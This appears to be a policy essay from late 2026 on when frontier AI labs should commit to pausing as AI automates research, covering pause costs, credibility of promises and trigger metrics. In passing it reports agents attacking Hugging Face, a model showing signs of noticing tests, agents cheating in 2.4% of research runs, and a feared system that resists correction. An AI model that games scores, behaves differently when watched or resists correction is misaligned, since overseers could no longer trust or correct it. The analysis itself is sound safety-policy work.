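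The new safeguards might eventually delay research more than the pauses did, and a company that counts only the days when training stopped will miss this delay. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If this overhead applied to all experiment compute and the total number of chips stayed the same, researchers would have about a sixth less compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's weights, that would slow algorithmic research by about 8%. Over six months, the company would lose as much algorithmic research as in a complete two-week stop. The true slowdown is probably smaller, since only some experiment compute goes to activity that needs monitoring.

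### What releases and rankings show

OpenAI remained close to the front. In August it slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the threshold and would need stronger safeguards. By October, GPT-6 Astra was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

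OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about six weeks after it resumed training. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

This rules out a collapse, but it can't show whether OpenAI lost a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra already existed by early August, so its October score mostly reflects work from before the second pause, and perhaps from before the first. OpenAI ranked joint first with GPT-6 Astra and second with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two rankings come from different indexes, and a company can drop a place just because a rival improved.

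Even on a single index, the effect would be hard to see. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic's recent models have gained about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index. At that pace, the pauses could have directly caused a loss of at most two points, or less if they were partial. Mythos Preview alone was almost six points above the earlier trend, so a two-point loss could easily fall within the ordinary variation between models.

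Release dates aren't much better evidence of lost research progress. When OpenAI delayed Astra's release to add safeguards, the researchers developing its successor could continue any work the new controls allowed. A company can also bring a release forward after a pause to avoid losing customers, which would make it look as if the pause hadn't slowed research.

Another problem with rankings is that Anthropic slowed down in the same months. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. At the end of the month it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some were still paused. If two companies each lose two weeks, neither falls behind the other, so a ranking shows no loss.

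That overlap is also evidence about the argument's fifth premise, that rivals continue while the leader pauses. Two of the closest rivals slowed down within weeks of each other. Anthropic was dealing with its own security incidents, so this doesn't show that a company will stop because a competitor has. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter on pacing, which both companies had endorsed.

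Nolan also describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. If so, they probably chose pauses they could tolerate. The progress lost in these pauses would then be a poor guide to how much a company would lose in a pause that started at a bad time and lasted until it had solved a difficult problem.

### What a developer could measure

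A developer could estimate the effect of a pause much better from its internal records. Most usefully, it could compare what happened with a schedule written before the pause that gave the expected dates and test scores of coming models. The developer would also need dated scores for unreleased models, because public releases are too infrequent to show a change of two weeks.

OpenAI's research jobs restarted at different times after its first pause, so the company could also estimate the lost progress by comparing how fast similar projects moved before, during and after the restrictions. It could use projects that restarted early as a comparison for those that restarted later. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment jobs when moving work to the new environments, so it would have to compare projects of the same kind. It would also have to track where staff and chips went, because if people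 from a stopped project sped up another one, a simple comparison would count that gain as part of the loss.

Anthropic still has time to prepare such a test before January. It could record what it expected from a November run, then check how much the extra weeks of research improved the model and how much later its next advances came. Outsiders could see part of the result in its published record of pretraining loss.

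Independent evaluators could check these figures without publishing the methods behind them. In November OpenAI gave four groups, including METR, access to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Measuring the research progress lost to a pause would also require access to OpenAI's research schedules and computing records.

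## When a pause commitment should take effect

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the dates of their 2026 pauses as events unfolded. A developer that promises a pause in advance has to choose a date or a condition while guessing how fast its research will be moving when the pause begins.

When a pause commitment should take effect depends on how the developer's losses from a month's pause and its gains in safety change over time. Suppose the developer would lose 1 unit by pausing for a month now and 3 units by doing so in a year, while the gain in safety would rise from 2 units to 5. Its net gain would be 1 unit if it paused now and 2 if it waited. Rising losses alone are therefore not enough reason to pause early.

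A later pause may not set the leading developer back more than an earlier one. If developers follow the same capability curve, a month's pause always takes one month off the leader's calendar lead, so a leader that cares only about calendar lead should choose the pause date for its safety benefits alone. IFP adds that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, in which case the progress lost to a month's pause would also stop rising.

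A pause commitment can also become binding before work stops. A developer could bind itself in January to a pause that begins two years later, when some condition is met. Some arguments for acting early support only an early commitment, while others support stopping work early.

### The case for acting early

While the progress multiplier is still low, a pause loses less progress, so the promise is easier to keep.

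Acting early leaves more time to notice mistakes. Suppose staff need six weeks to find a flaw in a model. If research has sped up threefold, the company will by then have built four and a half months' worth of progress on the flawed model, measured at the old rate, instead of six weeks' worth. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. In the worst case, the developer can't undo the mistake. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) warns of a strongly superhuman system that resists correction, so that its developer can no longer retrain it, return to an earlier model or pause.

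People also understand more of the research while they still do much of it. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, the share would fall to about a millionth within four years. People don't need to read every token, but if they rely on summaries, they have to trust the AI that writes them, and one reason to pause would be to find out whether they can.

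A later pause may also be shorter, because rivals need less time to catch up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the rival would need about 13 months. Carlsmith notes that a pause might slow algorithmic progress if it reduced research and the compute available for experiments.

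### The case for waiting

A developer that pauses later will have better models to do its safety research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to work out alone how to align AI systems with what people intend. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for letting companies advance when they have a strong safety case. The companies would have more time with capable AIs, which could work on safety and on improving institutions.

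A developer that pauses later can also draw on more evidence of danger. OpenAI's first pause in 2026 came just after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company knew which jobs to stop and what to fix. A developer that stopped before anything had gone wrong would have to guess at both. It might also find less support, since Carlsmith expects political will to increase as direct evidence of the threats grows.

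A leader may have more capability to spare if it pauses later. In the earlier example of two developers three months apart, suppose the leader paused for a month once research ran at four times its old speed. Its calendar lead would shrink as much as in an early pause, but the capability gap would still be twice what it was at the start.

An early pause may also end before it matters. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to slow down without falling behind. A developer with a three-month lead can do this for three months. If it uses those months on 2026 models, it will have no lead left to use on 2027 models unless it pulls ahead again.

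### Why people may not believe a promise to pause late

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why even a well-meaning government can have trouble making believable promises. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it will never build dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy, and people know this. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Building the dams is the best choice at that point, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

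Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today includes an action that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains that this can happen even if the government and its citizens want the same thing and nothing unexpected occurs. It happens because people act early, based on what they expect the government to do later.

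A promise to pause can have the same problem. Some of its benefits come before the pause, if people believe the promise. Rivals may feel less pressure to rush their own safety tests, and employees who worry about safety may stay. By the time the pause is due, the developer already has these benefits and can't lose them by breaking its word. If research has been speeding up, a month's pause would also mean giving up more progress than ever before. Rivals and staff can foresee this, so they may expect the developer to break the promise and act as if it had never made one.

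If the developer learns that its models are safer than it feared, it may be right to cancel the pause, and doing so would not be time inconsistency. But outsiders will struggle to tell whether the developer has really learned this or is making an excuse. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules partly because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them.

### A promise that is worth keeping at 1 but not at 3

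In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer promises to pause for one month. We measure each benefit by how many old-rate months of progress the developer would give up for it. The developer values the safety work it can do during the pause at 2 months, and the benefits of having its promise believed before the pause at 1.5. By pausing, it loses a number of old-rate months of progress equal to the progress multiplier at the time.

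| Multiplier when the pause is due | Gain from keeping the promise, judged on the day | Gain from the whole promise, judged in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2.5 | The developer keeps it |
| 2 | 0 | +1.5 | The developer could go either way |
| 3 | −1 | +0.5 | The developer breaks it, though it would gain from being unable to |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 | The developer has no reason to make it |

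The third row shows time inconsistency. In advance, the developer expects to gain 3.5 from a credible promise and lose 3 by pausing, so it wants to make the promise and be believed. When the time comes to pause, it can gain only the 2 units from safety work, so it continues its research. Everyone can foresee this, so the developer doesn't get the 1.5 that depends on being believed either. In the fourth row, the developer would lose more than it gained by pausing even if it could bind itself perfectly.

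The result depends on measuring the loss from a pause in months of progress at the old rate. A developer that counted only its calendar lead would lose the same amount at every multiplier, so if it kept the promise in the first row, it would keep it in every row.

### Penalties, enforcement and earlier triggers

At a multiplier of 3, the developer gains 1 unit by breaking its promise. A penalty slightly above 1 would deter it if the penalty were certain. If outsiders would catch a violation only half the time, the penalty would have to be slightly above 2. The penalty would also have to grow with the multiplier, because at a multiplier of 4 the gain is 2.

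Suppose instead that a regulator has a 50% chance of catching the developer and stopping the work, but can't impose a penalty. The developer will still try to break its promise, because the worst that can happen is the pause it had promised anyway. If the regulator can stop the work and also punish the developer, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to deter it, half of what would be needed if the regulator could only punish. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. To enforce a research pause, a government would also need authority over models a company uses only internally.

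If the pause takes effect when the multiplier reaches 1.5, the developer gains half a unit by keeping its promise, so nobody has to enforce it. This works only if an early pause is nearly as useful as a later one. If the safety work were worth only 1 unit at that stage, the developer would break the early promise too.

Economists have suggested other remedies for central banks' temptation to allow more inflation than they promised. One is for a bank to build a reputation by consistently fighting inflation, so that people come to expect low inflation. Similarly, a developer that kept its commitments to several short pauses might convince people that it would keep the next one. Reputation would give the developer less reason to keep a commitment to a single pause just before full automation if it thought it would never need anyone's trust again.

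Another remedy is for an AI company to give the decision to a board or outside body that cares more about safety than its managers do. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that a country can similarly do better with an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a body that valued the month of safety work at 3.5 instead of 2 would keep the promise at a multiplier of 3.

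Kydland and Prescott also suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to change policy on impulse. A developer could similarly promise six months' notice before weakening its pause policy. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that rules of this kind have to be simple, which makes it hard to respond to unforeseen events. If automated research doubled the rate of progress, six months' notice would mean keeping an outdated rule through what used to be a year's worth of progress.

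### Whether a later pause buys more safety

Waiting for better models makes sense if they speed up safety research about as much as capability research. Lermen argues that they won't, because developers can score capability research automatically. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best publicly reported model solved about 20% when the test came out in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, partly because a model may behave well when it notices it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings during tests, it found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

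*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, develops this argument. It assumes that the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. Someone still has to combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. That takes judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as how far good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. If developers train these AIs to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

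The mistakes are also likely to be related. Suppose ten independent safety checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All ten would miss it only once in ten billion cases. If copies of one model carry out all ten checks and share a blind spot, they could all miss it 10% of the time. In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but here the developer might already have deployed a dangerous model by then.

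The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault at a time in small open-weight models. The ten faults included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The agents reduced all ten, including on tests they had never seen, and their methods also worked on larger models.

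Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. The setup favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

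The two papers are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that people already knew how to measure. A developer that waits to pause could probably fix many more known faults in a month's pause. But waiting might not help it much in judging whether a model is safe overall, which it needs to know before it resumes.

If AI speeds up safety research less than capability research, a later pause produces less safety work for the progress lost, but the developer also needs it more. Suppose AI makes capability research three times as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. Measured at the pre-AI rate, a one-month pause then gives up three months of capability progress and produces one and a half months of safety work, half as much per month of progress lost as before. But in each month without a pause, safety research falls another month and a half behind. To keep the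 two in step, the developer would have to stop capability research for half of every month while safety work continued.

An early pause wouldn't prevent safety research from falling behind later. A month's pause at the old rate would put safety research one month ahead, but at the later speeds that head start would last only about 20 days. A lag in safety research is therefore more a reason to keep slowing capability research for as long as the lag lasts than to take one long pause early.

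### A proposal to stop at twice the old speed

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), published by Forethought, proposes a way to build these risks into company safety policies. It treats AI that could triple the pace of software progress, compared with 2020–2023, as a dangerous capability. If improvements in a company's training methods previously halved the compute needed each year, tripling the pace would cut it to an eighth in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without using more compute, but starting from far more capable AI.

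Davidson wants companies to act before they get that far. A company would pause if it made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the reason. If AI was very likely the reason, a year's worth of progress in six months would be enough. Because progress might jump from double to triple speed with little warning, the company would also test whether its models could do a set of research tasks on their own.

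The company could continue if it had strong enough protections. These include security that even a well-resourced government couldn't break, monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that must approve major decisions. With less confidence, Davidson also suggests a limit on how fast the company advances, and a rule that it use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment research as on capability research.

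In the example above, a multiplier of 2 was also the last point at which the developer had no reason to break its promise. The match is a coincidence, but the plan rightly calls for a pause before the developer would lose the most by pausing. The plan also lets a company exceed its speed limit, or drop the rule on alignment computing, if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. These exceptions make the promise more credible because they remove the cases in which the company would be most tempted to break it. But they also excuse the company from those rules in a close race, unless someone independent decides which competitors are less cautious.

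Anthropic may already have reached the warning level. On Cotra's reading of METR's estimate, Anthropic's software has been improving two to three times as fast as it did before October 2025. Six months at two and a half times the earlier pace would bring 15 months of software progress, which is more than the plan allows if AI is very likely the cause. METR used 2024–2025 as its baseline instead of 2020–2023, and thought factors other than AI had contributed at first. In August Anthropic was still planning the research it would need to defend itself against the best-resourced attackers, so it probably also lacked at least one of the protections. Davidson calls the plan a rough research note, and it doesn't bind any company.

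### When restraint helps and when it harms

Carlsmith contrasts burning a lead with "dropping out of the race", in which a developer slows down even though others will overtake it. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research for everyone's benefit, but the developers still racing continue to pose the danger that the one that dropped out was trying to avoid.

How much a pause helps depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you have a reason to rush too, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. The countries could therefore settle into both rushing or both holding back. A promise to hold back could move them from the first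 to the second, but only if it is believable.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile, assuming for simplicity that everybody stops. During a delay, people may die from diseases or catastrophes, such as nuclear war, that safe superintelligence might have prevented. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must then cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy at first, while researchers are making the simplest improvements, and harder after several years.

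If other risks are growing, the best time to pause comes earlier, because the world would be safer during a pause now than during one later. Carlsmith's example is biological weapons, which may become easier to make as AI spreads.

Restraint can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing it worldwide would put too much power in one government or project. Democracies might also give up their lead to authoritarian states, and a badly run pause could turn people against the idea. One company's decision to slow down is much less likely to concentrate power, but it also gains less time.

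Carlsmith thinks a developer should have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and that the standard might have to change if less careful projects were catching up. He considers it misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes. A company writing a pause commitment would therefore choose a series of points at which it has to justify continuing, instead of one date.

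### What is still possible in December 2026

A developer can no longer pause before automation begins. METR estimates that AI has probably already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. A frontier developer that commits to a pause today already has more to lose from pausing than it did before automation, and the potential loss is still growing.

It can still act before full automation, but how early it acts matters a great deal because most of the speed-up comes late in the process. The table combines two earlier simplifications, that AI does its share of the tasks without using any human time and that Greenblatt's formula converts the researcher speed-up into progress.

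| Share of research tasks AI does | Researcher speed-up | Old-rate months lost in a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 8.7 |

A company that paused at 75% automation would lose less than half as much as one that paused at 95%, though both could say they had stopped before full automation. If compute or people limit research more than the formula assumes, the figures in the last rows are too high.

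The share of tasks that AI does is also hard to observe. Under these assumptions, a doubled pace of progress means that AI does about 80% of the work. Anthropic's own figure for August, which counts only work that AI does with high-level supervision, was 26%. Both figures could be right, because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely. But a pause commitment tied to "80% automation" would take effect at very different times depending on the definition. Even with a definition, a company can fail to notice that it has crossed the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

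It is also unclear how much time remains. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lermen cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May estimated a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

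A company that expects full automation in 2032 could reasonably spend a year or two improving its tests before choosing a trigger. If full automation arrived in 2027, it would still be working on those tests. The company can adopt a provisional trigger now without losing any research time until the trigger is reached, and it can replace the trigger with a better one, provided it gives notice.

Some people inside the companies already think the time to slow down is close. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports Jakub Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry has shared safety requirements with outside backing. According to Fortune (2026), his employer, OpenAI, acknowledged in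 September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. It would have to know this before its last chance to pause.

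## How to define and detect the point that triggers a pause

A developer that promises to pause when automated research becomes too fast has to say how to tell when that has happened. A trigger that is too sensitive makes the company pause unnecessarily. If the trigger responds late, the company gives up more progress by pausing because research has already sped up.

| Trigger | When it takes effect | How a company could get round it | Who could check it |
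|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | On the day chosen, whatever AI can do by then | Finish the riskiest training runs first | Anyone |
| Benchmark result | Possibly before research speeds up | Test the model with unfavourable settings | Evaluators who can test unreleased models |
| Share of research AI does | While people are handing over the work | Keep people nominally in charge | Evaluators with access to work records |
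| Progress multiplier | After months of faster progress | Choose a fast baseline, or credit other causes | Evaluators with access to internal scores |
| Pretraining loss | Before a model has finished training | Make the loss look worse on purpose | Evaluators who can run the raw model |

A date is the simplest trigger because nobody has to measure anything, but it takes no account of how AI develops. Forecasts of full automation in the previous section ranged from 2027 to 2032, so a pause fixed for January 2029 could come more than a year too late or three years too early. A date may work better as a backstop. For example, a company could promise to stop on that day unless a reliable measurement showed it was still below some other threshold.

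### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, used to contain a pause trigger tied to capability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the policy had committed Anthropic to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge.

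Anthropic mostly cited competitors to explain why it narrowed its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These reasons depend on rivals continuing while the leader pauses, and they would apply even if AI had not sped up research.

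The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy stated that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an online summary of the February version, Anthropic must publish an "affirmative case" once its AI crosses the threshold for automated research. This document identifies the risks from misaligned models and the measures against them. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or research.

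Anthropic loses very little research progress by writing a document, so faster research gives it little extra reason to break this promise. In that respect, the new promise is more believable than the old one. But the new promise doesn't give the company extra time for safety work, which is the point of a pause.

### Twice as fast as what

The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It keeps the published risk reports and external review but has a new threshold, which Cotra describes. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

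This wording makes the threshold easier to cross than it might seem, because a forecast of doubled progress is enough and nobody has to prove that AI caused it. METR's estimate of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace by October, mainly because of AI, could therefore satisfy both conditions. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace, the estimate might fall short, since Lifland and colleagues attribute only a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI.

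The choice of baseline also affects when the pause is triggered. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A company that used the earlier pace as its baseline would have come close to a multiplier of 2 before AI did much research. If it used the later pace, progress would have to reach 3.8 times the earlier pace to give the same multiplier.

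Anthropic has changed the definition at least twice since February. In April, after readers said the wording was unclear, Anthropic (2026) clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress and described the change as minor. Another version followed in July. Clearer definitions are useful, but a company that can reword a threshold while approaching it could also use the rewording to delay crossing it.

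### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the baseline as the speed of the same work without AI. The threshold in the July policy uses a past rate of progress as its baseline, so the two comparisons could differ. For example, without AI, Anthropic might now be progressing more slowly than it did in 2025 because the easy improvements are gone.

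METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had.

Published estimates of the speed-up rose that autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. About six weeks later, METR published its index estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

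A pause commitment has to specify how to treat an interval like that. A company that had promised to pause once its best estimate reached 2 could have kept going at 1.9. If it had promised to pause unless it could rule out a factor of 2, it would have had to stop. If it had promised to pause only after ruling out any value below 2, it could have continued for some time.

METR's reviews also show that a reviewer's conclusion can depend heavily on the evidence a company chooses to present. In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

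METR mainly criticised a staff survey on how people used the model. It faulted the sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that overlooks this could keep reporting low risk while the progress it would lose in a pause keeps growing.

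### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a stronger response than Anthropic's current policy, but at a much later point. If a model reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

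Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before the second condition took effect. The framework also had a lower level, "High", for models that helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. That level called for stronger security but not a halt.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two thresholds for automated AI research. The first was for AI that substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The second was for AI that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. The framework called for tighter security for model weights at both thresholds. The 2020–2024 baseline included slow years before reasoning models, so Google DeepMind would reach a doubling sooner than a company that measured against its fastest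 earlier rate.

### Benchmarks as an earlier warning

A multiplier can only show that progress has already sped up. Benchmarks might provide an earlier warning, because they can test a model's abilities before anyone has relied on it for months of research.

Companies are running out of suitable tests, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Saturation is arguably already a warning, but a company can always reply that the test was too easy and write a harder one. A commitment to pause should therefore specify the triggering score before any model reaches it.

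The test also has to cover unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists index scores that Anthropic published in December for three of them. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that difference is nearly three months of progress, which a trigger limited to public models would have missed.

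Outsiders can't recalculate these scores. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's research ability before release, it too relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

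A company could also stay under a limit through its choice of test settings. Anthropic's December charts show Claude's scores with the best internal setup and OpenAI's models' scores with the publicly available one. A company close to a threshold could instead weaken its own model's setup by giving it less time to think or worse tools. If the commitment specified the setup in advance, evaluators could at least see when the company departed from it.

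### The share of research that AI does

In September, Anthropic proposed measuring research automation more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so they can verify such figures.

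A trigger based on the share of work AI does would need frequent measurement. Anthropic's figure for work done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, or about five percentage points a month. A company that had promised to pause at 20% but checked only every three months could have reached almost 35% before it noticed.

A company could also stay below the limit by having people approve work they barely look at. Suppose its reviewers have a total of 300 hours a week to check 600 pieces of AI work, or half an hour for each. If the number of pieces rises to 6,000, they have only three minutes for each piece, but the company can still report that people supervise all the work.

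It therefore helps to track several metrics together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14, including how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and which permissions they give AI systems. Others cover what AI systems do wrong, such as attempting subversion or making errors that human reviewers miss. If AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

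The paper also suggests tracking capital's share of research spending, which would tend to rise if companies replaced researchers with chips and AI. Some of this data is commercially sensitive, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the distribution of computing power from public sources, though less accurately.

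Several of the metrics concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. A company could base its trigger on this gap instead of on speed. It would pause when people could no longer check the research properly and resume once they could, whereas a trigger based only on speed provides no condition for ending the pause.

### Limits on pretraining loss

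Laws in California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as a threshold for safety duties, but most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which a company can calculate before it starts reinforcement learning.

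The company gives the raw model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. With N tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity. On OpenAI's test text, taken from its own code, the loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 48%.

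In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for using this number to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. It covers a broad range of abilities and doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary tests. It might also reveal abilities that nobody is testing for yet. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

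In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the company's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would enter the range about two and a half months after its November model and pass below it about a month and a half later. At the old rate, it would have taken almost a year and a half to enter the range.

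Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's models illustrate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Conversely, OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index.

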